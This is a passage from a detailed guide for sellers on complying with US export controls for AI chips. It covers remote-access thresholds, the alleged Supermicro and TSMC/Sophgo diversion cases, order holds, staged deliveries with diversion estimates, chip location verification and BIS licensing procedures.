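A list of tenants and their owners is the most direct evidence about remote access. It can be out of date within a month, and a new data center may not have tenants yet. If a tenant is a reseller, the list is incomplete until the seller knows who the reseller's customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give them that information.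 An operator may therefore have to renegotiate with its tenants before it can answer the seller's question.

Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is sufficient in all cases and that none is essential. The source of the evidence probably matters more than the amount. A lease confirmed by the landlord and a power contract confirmed by the utility are stronger evidence than a thick file that the buyer compiled.

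### Chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

A foundry's main uncertainty can be what chip it is making. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that these turned out to be the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, claims in a letter that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies (chips before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 and that Sophgo was its front company. Moolenaar was pressing for stricter enforcement, so his figure is best read as an allegation.

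A careful address check would not have revealed this. The foundry needed to know how powerful the finished product would be, and BIS explains why that is difficult:

- The designer may misstate the chip's performance.
- The contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how the chip will perform.
- The customer can order a chip with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the number at which an existing red flag applied, and have another company package it into something more powerful.

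After the discovery, BIS relied less on what designers claimed. Its January 2025 rule introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled, and tied it to measures that manufacturers can verify. The foundry knows which production process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. In a related rule that month, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

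Moolenaar's letter says that BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created doubt about whether foundries still had to do these checks in every case, but that the foundries generally complied. The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption and gives designers in the countries that need licenses fewer ways to overcome it.

For sellers of finished servers, a customer's honesty is a poor thing to investigate during a hold, because they would have to rely mostly on the customer's own statements. They can much more easily verify whether a building has a megawatt of spare power.

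### The Supermicro indictment

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the indictment describes as a broker and "fixer".

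According to the allegations described in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* adds that the servers allegedly passed through Supermicro facilities in Taiwan. In The Vanguard USA's account, the $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought, though press reports often describe all of it as diverted.

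The alleged methods targeted the evidence a seller or an inspector would rely on. Prosecutors describe misleading documents and an intermediary that posed as the customer. They also say Sun and another broker set up thousands of nonworking "dummy" servers in a warehouse to pass a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China and Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer.

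Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that his trial has moved to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says it was a victim of the scheme. The company ended Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is running its own investigation, complained on 13 November 2026 that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive.

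If the allegations are true, the case shows a serious limit of an ordinary hold. A sales manager and a board member were allegedly helping the buyer, whereas most procedures assume that the deception comes from outside the company. People in those positions could explain away a red flag, or tell the buyer which documents would satisfy the compliance team. A hold is little use against them if they can lift it themselves or pressure the person who can. For very large orders, the seller should probably have an outside auditor choose when to visit the site and whom to speak to, and report to directors who have no role in the sale.

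### How holds fail

The easiest way for a buyer to get around a hold is to place the same order through a sister company, a straw purchaser or another seller. If the first seller has blocked only the buyer's name, the new order will look legitimate. The seller should also compare the addresses, directors, phone numbers, payers and order details of new orders with those of the held order. If an unknown company asks for a hundred identically configured servers three days after the Malaysian order goes on hold, the seller should find out why.

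A second seller has none of this history, and the buyer may give it better prepared answers after learning from the first attempt. The first seller can reduce this problem by reporting its concern to BIS, which can send is-informed letters to other suppliers, but only if BIS acts before the second seller ships.

Holds also fail when sales staff can release them. Even an honest salesperson may believe a longtime customer's explanation, particularly in the last week of a quarter. Sales staff can provide information about the customer, but they shouldn't decide whether it is good enough. They also shouldn't be able to clear the hold by editing the order. If someone replaces the forwarder's address with a more plausible one, the system may treat the problem as solved, but the seller still needs to know why the first address was wrong. Any change to the buyer, site or user should therefore go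 back to the person reviewing the hold.

If a hold has no deadline, the order may be released before anyone has resolved the doubt about the buyer. This can happen when nobody follows up, the employee who raised the doubt leaves, and a colleague releases the order months later while clearing old files. The seller may also never decide, leaving the buyer to wait indefinitely for what is effectively a refusal. Even when the seller is actively checking the buyer, the evidence can go out of date during a long hold. A tenant list from June may be wrong by December, so the seller should recheck facts that change quickly just before it ships.

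### The honest buyer's complaint

Most of the burden of a hold may fall on buyers who have done nothing wrong. Three days after the November 2026 rule took effect, Morales reported that TSMC had paused shipments while chip designers showed that their products complied (*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). The pause reportedly affected designers outside China too (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026). The presumption covers production processes that are about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars, so many of the designers probably had nothing to do with AI data centers.

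An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia, the newspaper that first reported the pause, that the pause would delay chip developers worldwide and "hit many emerging startups in many Asian nations". TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and the reports don't give its length or the number of shipments. The complaint is still plausible, because a large company can often sell something else while it waits, but a startup may have only one product. New companies also raise more red flags because they have short histories and few records.

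The seller can do several things to make a hold fairer:

- Ask early. If the buyer answers the standard questions before it places an order, the hold may never be necessary. The EAR already contain a questionnaire for some chip designers, which CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form* reproduces, and BIS's May 2025 list could serve the same purpose for server buyers.
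- Tell the buyer what is missing. "Compliance review" gives an honest company nothing to work with. The seller should name the fact it needs but avoid describing exactly which document would satisfy it, since that would also help a forger.
- Accept other evidence. An operator bound by confidentiality clauses might let an independent auditor read its tenant contracts and report who owns the tenants. The seller would still need enough detail to satisfy Note 3, and BIS has not said whether an auditor's summary would do.
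- Set a deadline for the seller too. The buyer should get a decision within a fixed number of days after it supplies the evidence, and keep its place in the allocation queue until then.
- Allow a second opinion. Someone who did not place the hold should review it if the buyer objects.
- Put the arrangement in the contract. Morrison Foerster recommend clauses that state what triggers a suspension and how long it lasts. These give the seller a clear right to pause, and they give the buyer some protection against an open-ended delay.

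A buyer might also ask for the order to be released automatically if the seller misses its own deadline. The seller can't agree to that, because a missed deadline doesn't resolve a red flag. It could instead offer to let the buyer cancel without a penalty.

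## Limiting quantities and delivering in stages

A seller that has cleared a buyer may still be wrong about it. The seller can limit the damage by selling fewer chips than the buyer wants. It can also deliver the order in portions, called tranches, and check what happened to each one before sending the next.

Quantity limits can come from the seller or from a government. A seller that caps a new customer at 500 chips can raise the cap whenever it likes, but if a license allows 500 chips, exporting any more is unlicensed. A seller usually bases its cap on how far it trusts the buyer. A government may instead want to limit the computing power that reaches a whole country, and a cap set for that reason is not evidence that any particular buyer is honest.

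### Quantity caps in US licensing

The most detailed recent terms concern China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, replacing a presumption of denial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit at roughly 20,900, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at about 36,000.

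The volume cap limits total shipments to China to 50 percent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. If US users had received 400,000 such chips, China's ceiling would be 200,000. The cap is not especially tight. The memo cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories were expected to make in 2026.

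Several other conditions come with the cap. The rule's summary in the Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify that:

- there is enough supply of the chip in the United States;
- making chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from US users;
- the recipient has shown that its security procedures are sufficient;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips to verify their performance.

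The laboratory test confirms what the chip is, which helps enforce the TPP limit, but it provides no information about the buyer. Tang and Tran add that routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

The terms also require the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce these requirements well, because chips can move after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and US officials have little leverage inside China. The volume cap should be easier to audit, since the exporter's sales records show how many chips it shipped to each country.

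According to A&O Shearman, the November 2026 rule still allows exports to China by this route. But a US license doesn't guarantee a sale. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized two Gulf companies, the UAE AI company G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the administration's description of the terms for Middle Eastern licenses as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which is too vague for another seller to copy.

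Licensing for the region has since become easier. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS now presumes it will approve applications for the UAE, and A&O Shearman reports the same presumption for Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. The 2025 quantities therefore seem to be limits on two particular approvals, not a ceiling for other Gulf buyers. Section 744.24 still applies, and an operator with 35,000 of these chips could cross its threshold by renting less than 1% of them to a Chinese company.

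Accounts from 2025 may also mention a cap that no longer exists. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for "low processing performance" would have let companies in many countries each receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, argued that smugglers would defeat a cap per company because anyone could register a shell company online for a few thousand dollars and use its allowance to import chips worth $42.5 million.

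Burga's objection applies equally to a seller's own cap. If the seller limits each customer to 500 chips, a buyer with four shell companies can order 2,000. The cap has to cover the buyer's whole corporate group, and the seller has to check customers against each other, as it would when holding an order. Even then, the seller can't see what the buyer orders from other suppliers.

### How many chips reach the remote access threshold

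Converting the § 744.24 threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP into a number of chips requires the TPP of one chip. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

BIS has not translated the threshold into hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes these estimates:

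| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The H100 figure is sensitive to rounding. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 chips total 12,000,656 TPP, just over the threshold. Some calculations use 15,824 TPP per chip, in which case it takes 759 chips to exceed the threshold. A seller whose order is lawful by only one chip needs the manufacturer's exact figures and should probably change the order anyway.

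As hardware improves, it also takes fewer chips to exceed the threshold. A restricted company would need about 95 eight-chip H100 servers to exceed it, but only four GB300 racks. Staff who think of the limit as "about 750 chips" will miss sales of newer hardware that are well above the threshold.

Whether § 744.24 applies depends on how much computing power a customer can access, not on the size of the data center alone. If an operator has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to one Chinese company, that company has access to about 11.1 million TPP, and the section does not require a license. If the operator rents the company another 100, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the section applies.

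According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to add together the computing power that several restricted customers can access. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they have access to about 15.8 million TPP. The section refers to access for the plural "companies", which suggests that BIS would add them together. A seller should use the combined figure until BIS says otherwise.

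### Why splitting the chips between sites doesn't help

An operator might put 400 H100s in each of two buildings and rent all of them to the same Chinese company. Each building would provide about 6.3 million TPP. But if the buildings are "linked data centers", the operator has to add their TPP together, and the total of about 12.7 million is over the threshold.

As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the definition, data centers are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The buildings don't need a private cable between them. The rule treats the sites as one because the customer can use them that way. Software can send half of a job to each building, and the customer may not know which building is doing the work.

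The definition leaves some room for argument. An internet connection alone can't make data centers "linked", because almost all of them have one and the word would exclude nothing. Two sites might also share a billing system without sharing any computing work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be hard to apply and advises companies to document their method. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. The separation has to be real, so if the operator can rejoin the sites by changing a software setting, a seller should ask who controls that setting and how anyone would notice the change.

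A customer can also divide its work among unrelated operators. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten operators, it has access to 7,000 chips, but no operator exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP threshold unless the sites are linked. Discussing thresholds in general, several members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. That would bring many ordinary users under scrutiny, including researchers and startups.

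Splitting a large training job between distant sites has technical drawbacks, so ten separate clusters are usually less useful than one large one. According to The National Law Review, BIS can also require a license in a particular case by informing the company. But BIS first has to learn about the arrangement, and each of the ten operators sees only its own part.

### A tranche schedule

Suppose a data center operator in Thailand with a US parent orders 8,000 H100s. The seller has cleared the sale, and no license is required. But the operator is new, so the seller decides to deliver 2,000 chips at a time. The seller needs to settle five things before the first shipment.

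1. **The first quantity.** This should be no more than the site can install and power at once. Two thousand H100s fill 250 eight-chip servers and draw roughly 2.5 megawatts, before cooling. If the building has only one megawatt ready, most of the servers will sit in crates, where they are easiest to steal and hardest to check.
2. **An installation date.** The operator might have 30 days to put every server in a rack and switch it on. Without a date, the operator can always say that the missing servers are still on their way from the warehouse.
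3. **The check.** Someone the operator didn't choose should confirm that the servers are present and running, and find out who is using them.
4. **The release decision.** The reviewer should sit outside the sales team, as with a hold. Before releasing the next 2,000 chips, the reviewer also asks whether the tenants, the owners or the law have changed, because each shipment needs its own legal basis.
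5. **The stop rule.** This sets out which results pause the schedule and which end it.

The stop rule is the easiest of these to leave vague. By the third tranche, the seller is counting on the remaining revenue and its staff know the operator's staff, so almost any explanation for a problem will sound reasonable. It helps if the seller decides in advance what will stop deliveries. For example, it could pause them if the operator can't locate even one server, and resume only when that server is found. It could also pause them if the operator refuses to admit the auditor. If a server appears in another country without permission, the seller could end deliveries and refer the matter to its lawyers. The contract has to give the seller these rights and set out what happens to any money the operator has already paid for later tranches.

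Tranches can differ in size, but they need to be useful to the buyer, or an honest buyer will have good reason to refuse. A seller of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would deliver whole racks, so 2,000 chips would become 27 or 28 racks.

### How much staging reduces diversion

The following example uses assumed numbers. There is a 10 percent chance that the buyer intends to divert the chips. This reflects the general risk with new operators, because the seller shouldn't ship at all if there is an unexplained red flag about this buyer. A buyer that intends to divert the chips moves each tranche as soon as it arrives. A check after each tranche has a 60 percent chance of discovering the diversion, and if it does, the seller stops shipping.

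With a single shipment of 8,000 chips, expected diversion is 10 percent of the total, or 800 chips. With four tranches, a diverter always gets the first 2,000. It gets the second tranche only if the first check fails (40 percent), the third only if two checks fail (16 percent), and the fourth only if three fail (6.4 percent). On average it receives 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.624 tranches, or 3,248 chips. Expected diversion is 10 percent of that, or about 325 chips.

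In general, if p is the chance that the buyer is a diverter, q the size of each tranche, d the chance that a check catches diversion, and n the number of tranches, expected diversion is:

pq(1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

The check after the fourth tranche doesn't affect this figure because the seller has no chips left to withhold. The formula also assumes that the seller never recovers a diverted chip.

Staging thus prevents about 59 percent of the expected diversion in this example. The table shows how that figure changes with the assumptions. "Honest buyers stopped" means the share of honest buyers who face a false alarm before the final delivery, if each check has a 5 percent chance of raising one.

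| Delivery plan and buyer's behavior | Expected chips diverted | Honest buyers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One shipment of 8,000 | 800 | 0% |
| Four tranches of 2,000, checks catch 60% | 325 | 14% |
| Four tranches of 2,000, checks catch only 20% | 590 | 14% |
| Eight tranches of 1,000, checks catch 60% | 167 | 30% |
| Tranches of 500, 1,500, 2,000 and 4,000, checks catch 60% | 168 | 14% |
| Four tranches of 2,000, but a trick that works once always works | 440 | 14% |
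| Four tranches of 2,000, buyer waits for the last and then moves everything | 800 | 14% |

Even a perfect check would leave expected diversion at 200 chips, because the seller has to deliver the first tranche before it can inspect anything. Only a smaller first tranche would reduce that number further. Starting with 500 chips and ending with 4,000 works about as well as eight equal tranches and takes only three checks before the last delivery. The drawback is that the last delivery contains half of the order.

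The formula treats every check as an independent chance to catch the buyer. But a buyer with a warehouse of convincing dummy servers, like those alleged in the Supermicro case, could reuse them after every tranche. If 60 percent of diverters fail the first check and the others never fail one, expected diversion rises to 440 chips. The seller can reduce this problem by changing the inspection method and the inspector between tranches.

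Staging deliveries does not reduce expected diversion if the buyer is willing to wait. Such a buyer can leave the first 6,000 chips in place, pass every check, receive the last 2,000 and then move all 8,000, so expected diversion is back to 800. The clean checks may even make matters worse by encouraging the seller to relax. Three clean checks would justify lowering the 10 percent estimate to less than 1 percent if diverters always began with the first tranche, but they justify almost no change if the diverter waits for the last one.

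The remedy is to keep checking after the last delivery. Removing a thousand servers from a building takes time, so a check in the first month might find only some of them gone. But by then the seller has no more chips to withhold. It can stop supplying spare parts, refuse future orders and report what it has found, but it can't recover the servers. Later checks therefore mainly deter buyers that expect to need the seller again.

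An honest buyer's chance of passing all three checks is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so the schedule stops about 14 percent of honest buyers. Among 100 buyers like this one, 90 are honest, and the seller would wrongly stop about 13 of them. The seller would also catch about nine of the ten diverters before the last delivery, so most of the roughly 22 companies stopped would be honest.

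An alarm should therefore normally pause deliveries and start an inquiry. On these numbers, an alarm at the first check is correct about 57 percent of the time. That is far too often to ignore, but it doesn't justify treating the buyer as a smuggler. A quick second check using a different method would clear most of the honest buyers and cost much less than losing their business.

### Checking chips after delivery

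The 60 percent in the example is not based on data, and the real figure would depend heavily on how the seller carries out the check.

A site visit works best at short notice, with the inspector choosing which rooms and racks to open. The inspector should see the servers running, which the Supermicro dummies allegedly could not do. Serial number stickers are the easiest part to fake, so it is better for the inspector to log in to the server, read the chips' serial numbers there, and compare them with the seller's shipping records.

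The inspector can check a random sample of the servers instead of every one. Suppose 25 of the 250 servers in the first tranche are missing. If the inspector selects 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one will be missing. If only five of the 250 are missing, the chance falls to a little under half. Random sampling is therefore likely to detect large-scale diversion but can easily miss small losses. The inspector must make the selection, because an operator would choose servers it still has.

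Electricity records can help confirm that the servers are present between visits. Two hundred and fifty busy H100 servers draw megawatts of power, far more than dummy servers would. If consumption is a tenth of the expected level, the servers may be idle or somewhere else, and the seller should ask which. A dishonest operator could run other equipment to reach the expected consumption, but that is expensive.

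The same records are the only practical check on remote access, because a rented chip stays in its rack. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers already meter usage for billing. The seller can ask for each tenant's share of the computing power and compare the restricted tenants' total with the threshold, without seeing what the tenants are running. Monitoring the work itself takes much more intrusive data, and Tang and Tran's working group was wary of it for privacy reasons. Someone still has to check who owns each tenant, because usage records don't show that.

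A monthly statement from the operator that all servers are in place is easy to collect, but Morgan Lewis warns against taking "false comfort" in self-certifications.

A seller that inspects has to act on the results. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 BIS settlement that imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter whose violations rested on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. If an audit finds 40 servers missing and the seller ships the next tranche anyway, the audit report will be strong evidence against it.

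### Location verification

Visits are slow and expensive, so some researchers and legislators want chips to provide evidence of their location. In the most developed method, a trusted server sends a short message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometers of it. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers from Singapore.

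A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a particular server, but it can't prove that the chip has left. The trusted servers also have to be reasonably close to where the chips are supposed to be.

Nvidia has developed software that shows which country some of its chips are operating in. Tang and Tran reported in February 2026 that it appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The software would not help with the H100s in the example, or with the H200s that BIS may license for China. Nvidia says it can't use the software to disable a chip.

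Precision is another limit. Early prototypes locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not Singapore from Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. Moving a server between Singapore and Johor is still a reexport that may need a license.

Burga considers two ways to evade the check, the simpler of which is to take the chip offline. The missing reports show the seller which chip to investigate, though they don't prove diversion. This works only if the seller expects regular reports from every chip and follows up when they stop. Some honest customers, such as banks and government agencies, keep their servers off the internet for security, so the seller would have to arrange visits for them instead.

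The other way is to spoof the location. A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would need a device in Singapore that answers in its place. If each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored in the hardware, that device would need the key. Burga expects spoofing to be very difficult on a large scale. That seems right for ordinary smugglers, but Burga also advises against relying on such mechanisms in China or Russia, where a government could put much more effort into breaking them.

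Even perfect location data would miss remote access.

Tang and Tran's working group saw location verification mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. Using it this way also makes sense in a tranche schedule. If it places 1,990 of 2,000 chips in the right area, the inspector can spend the visit looking for the other ten.

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment, and exporters to tell BIS if they learn of diversion. The similarly named Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, concerns cloud services and would not require chips to report their location. Without a legal mandate, a seller that wants location reports has to get them by contract.

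Burga proposed an incentive instead of a mandate. Under the proposal, companies in countries with a high risk of diversion could have imported up to 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a license, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. BIS can't adopt the proposal as written because the "low processing performance" exception it would have amended no longer exists. A seller can still offer a similar incentive by delivering larger tranches to buyers that accept location checks. Those buyers get their chips sooner, and the seller is more likely to notice if the chips are moved.

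### When a staged delivery needs a license

A seller doesn't need permission from BIS to deliver a cleared sale in stages, but splitting an order into smaller deliveries doesn't remove a license requirement. A locally owned operator in Thailand needs a license for its first H100 just as it does for 8,000. Once BIS grants the license, the seller can deliver the licensed quantity in stages, as long as it meets the conditions for each delivery.

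Whether a sale needs a license can also change partway through delivery. Suppose the locally owned Thai operator had ordered 8,000 chips in September 2026, when Thailand was not yet subject to the license requirement. The seller could have delivered 2,000 in October without a license, but it would need one for any tranche shipped in December. Such a change is more likely the longer the schedule runs, so the contract should specify what happens to the remaining tranches if the law changes.

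The operator's conduct can have the same effect. Suppose the seller delivers the first 2,000 H100s to the US-owned operator, and a check finds that a Chinese company now rents 800 of them. The operator needed BIS authorization before providing that much computing power. The seller is affected too, because § 744.24 covers chips destined for a data center that "is providing" access above the threshold. On that wording, the second tranche needs a license even if the operator intends to use the new chips for Thai banks.

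Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then isn't enough. BIS warns that operators that continue without a license may "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't explain what happens if an operator applies in time but receives no answer. A seller with tranches due after that date should ask for a copy of the license before releasing them.

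## Asking the licensing authority before deciding

A seller that can't resolve a doubt through its own checks can either refrain from the sale or consult BIS. It can call, request an advisory opinion or apply for a license. If it suspects that it has already broken the rules, it can file a voluntary self-disclosure, which is a report of its own possible violation. Of these, only a license authorizes a sale that requires one, but getting it can take many months.

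| Channel | What the seller submits | Who answers | Time limit in the licensing rules | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call or email | A question | BIS licensing or enforcement staff | None | General help, but no formal decision |
| Advisory opinion | A written request describing the goods, parties and use | BIS | 30 days | BIS's reading of the rules for those facts |
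| License application | An electronic application with supporting documents | BIS, often with other departments | 90 days, with pauses | Permission for the sale as described |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | An account of a possible violation | BIS enforcement staff | None | Possibly a lower penalty, but no permission |

### Telephone calls and advisory opinions

The Office of Exporter Services, which helps companies with licensing, answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Calling works well for simple questions, such as how to file an application or whether a vague delivery date is a red flag. A seller that suspects a smuggling scheme should instead call the Office of Export Enforcement, which investigates violations.

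An official cannot authorize a shipment by telephone. Under BIS's *General provisions* in § 748.1 of the EAR, the agency gives a formal opinion or licensing decision only after reviewing a complete written submission. An official on the telephone has heard only the caller's version of the facts, which may be incomplete. A note of who said what is worth keeping, but mainly as evidence that the company took the question seriously.

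Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) concludes from the Lambda Research case that informal attempts to understand the rules can't replace a compliance program. Lambda, a US software company, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, many involving customers on the Entity List. BIS treated the company's lack of written procedures, trained staff and timely legal advice as aggravating factors.

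A seller can request an advisory opinion from BIS by mail, by email or through the BIS website. A request about whether a sale needs a license must include all available information on the parties and the intended use, along with model numbers and technical descriptions. BIS will then say whether the sale needs a license and, if asked, whether it would be likely to grant one. The agency warns that these answers "do not bind BIS to issuing a license in the future".

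An advisory opinion is more useful for resolving doubts about the law than doubts about the facts. In one, BIS could tell a seller whether two data centers that share only a billing system are "linked", whether to add together the computing power of two unrelated Chinese tenants, or whether an auditor's summary of the tenants satisfies Note 3. But if the seller doesn't know who is behind the Singapore reseller in the Malaysian order, BIS can only confirm what the seller already knows, that the sale needs a license if a Chinese company would have all hundred servers.

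The EAR specify the effect of an advisory opinion in one case. A seller of chipmaking equipment faces a red flag if its customer's factory is connected, for instance by a bridge or tunnel, to a factory that makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two buildings as one unless it has confirmed in an advisory opinion that the customer's production technology is not advanced. The red flags listed before the November 2026 rule include no equivalent for data centers.

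Opinions can also go out of date. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the old position on cloud computing to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Cloud companies could cite it until the November 2026 rule sharply narrowed it. A company that relied on the old opinion in 2024 can argue that it acted in good faith, but it can't be certain that BIS will agree, given the agency's new reading of its 2023 controls. Before relying on an opinion, a seller should check its date and whether BIS has since changed the underlying rule.

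### One application from filing to decision

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company is locally owned, so its order for a hundred H100 servers needs a license, and it still won't identify the reseller's customers. The server maker applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, describing the servers, the price, the parties and the intended use. It attaches a letter listing what it asked about the reseller and what the cloud company refused to answer.

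That letter is important because the server maker would be vouching for a claim it had reason to doubt if it simply copied the cloud company's statement that all the users were Malaysian.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the EAR, sets a time limit for each step. If the departments disagree all the way to the top, the limits add up to 90 days:

| Day | What happens |
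|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application by entering it in its system. |
| By 9 | BIS asks for missing information, decides the case itself, returns the application because the sale needs no license, or refers it to other departments. |
| By 39 | The reviewing departments recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. |
| By 53 | If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency panel, decides. |
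| By 69 | If a department appeals, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote. |
| By 85 | After another appeal, the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, decides by majority vote. |
| By 90 | A department that still disagrees can appeal to the President. |

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. The Defense Department's view is likely to matter a great deal for AI chips, because the department concentrates on goods that the US controls for national security and regional stability. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the legal basis. Under the rules, a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection to BIS's decision.

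The 90-day clock can stop, for example while the applicant answers questions. In the Malaysian case, a reviewer will almost certainly ask who the reseller's customers are, a question the seller couldn't answer during the hold. The days the seller spends trying to answer it don't count toward the 90.

The government can investigate a buyer in ways the seller can't. BIS reviews any available intelligence on the parties, and it can ask another government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. It can also run a pre-license check to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. If the cloud company or the Malaysian government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. Time spent on these steps generally doesn't count toward the 90 days either, provided officials meet their own deadlines.

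However, BIS rarely makes pre-license checks. It completed 54 in fiscal year 2025, roughly one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar year 2025. Approval of a seller's application therefore doesn't mean that an official has visited the data center.

### What each outcome allows

If BIS approves the application, the license covers only the goods, uses and parties that the seller described. For hardware, it also sets a maximum quantity and value. The seller may usually exceed the value by up to 10 percent, which helps if prices rise, but can't exceed the quantity. A license normally lasts four years.

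In a case like this one, BIS would probably attach conditions if it approved the sale at all. It might require the cloud company to drop the reseller or to report its tenants every quarter. The seller has to send each condition in writing to whichever party must follow it, and some licenses require a signed acknowledgment. The seller should check whether the conditions specify the building where the servers will run. Without such a condition, the license may not tie the servers to one site, because the general rules let a recipient change its address within the same country without a replacement license.

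A license is void from the day BIS issued it if the application or a supporting document contains a false or misleading statement. The rule isn't limited to false statements by the seller, so a forged tenant list from the buyer could presumably also void the license. BIS can also revoke a valid license without notice and order back a shipment in transit. A seller delivering in stages should therefore confirm that the license is still in force before each delivery.

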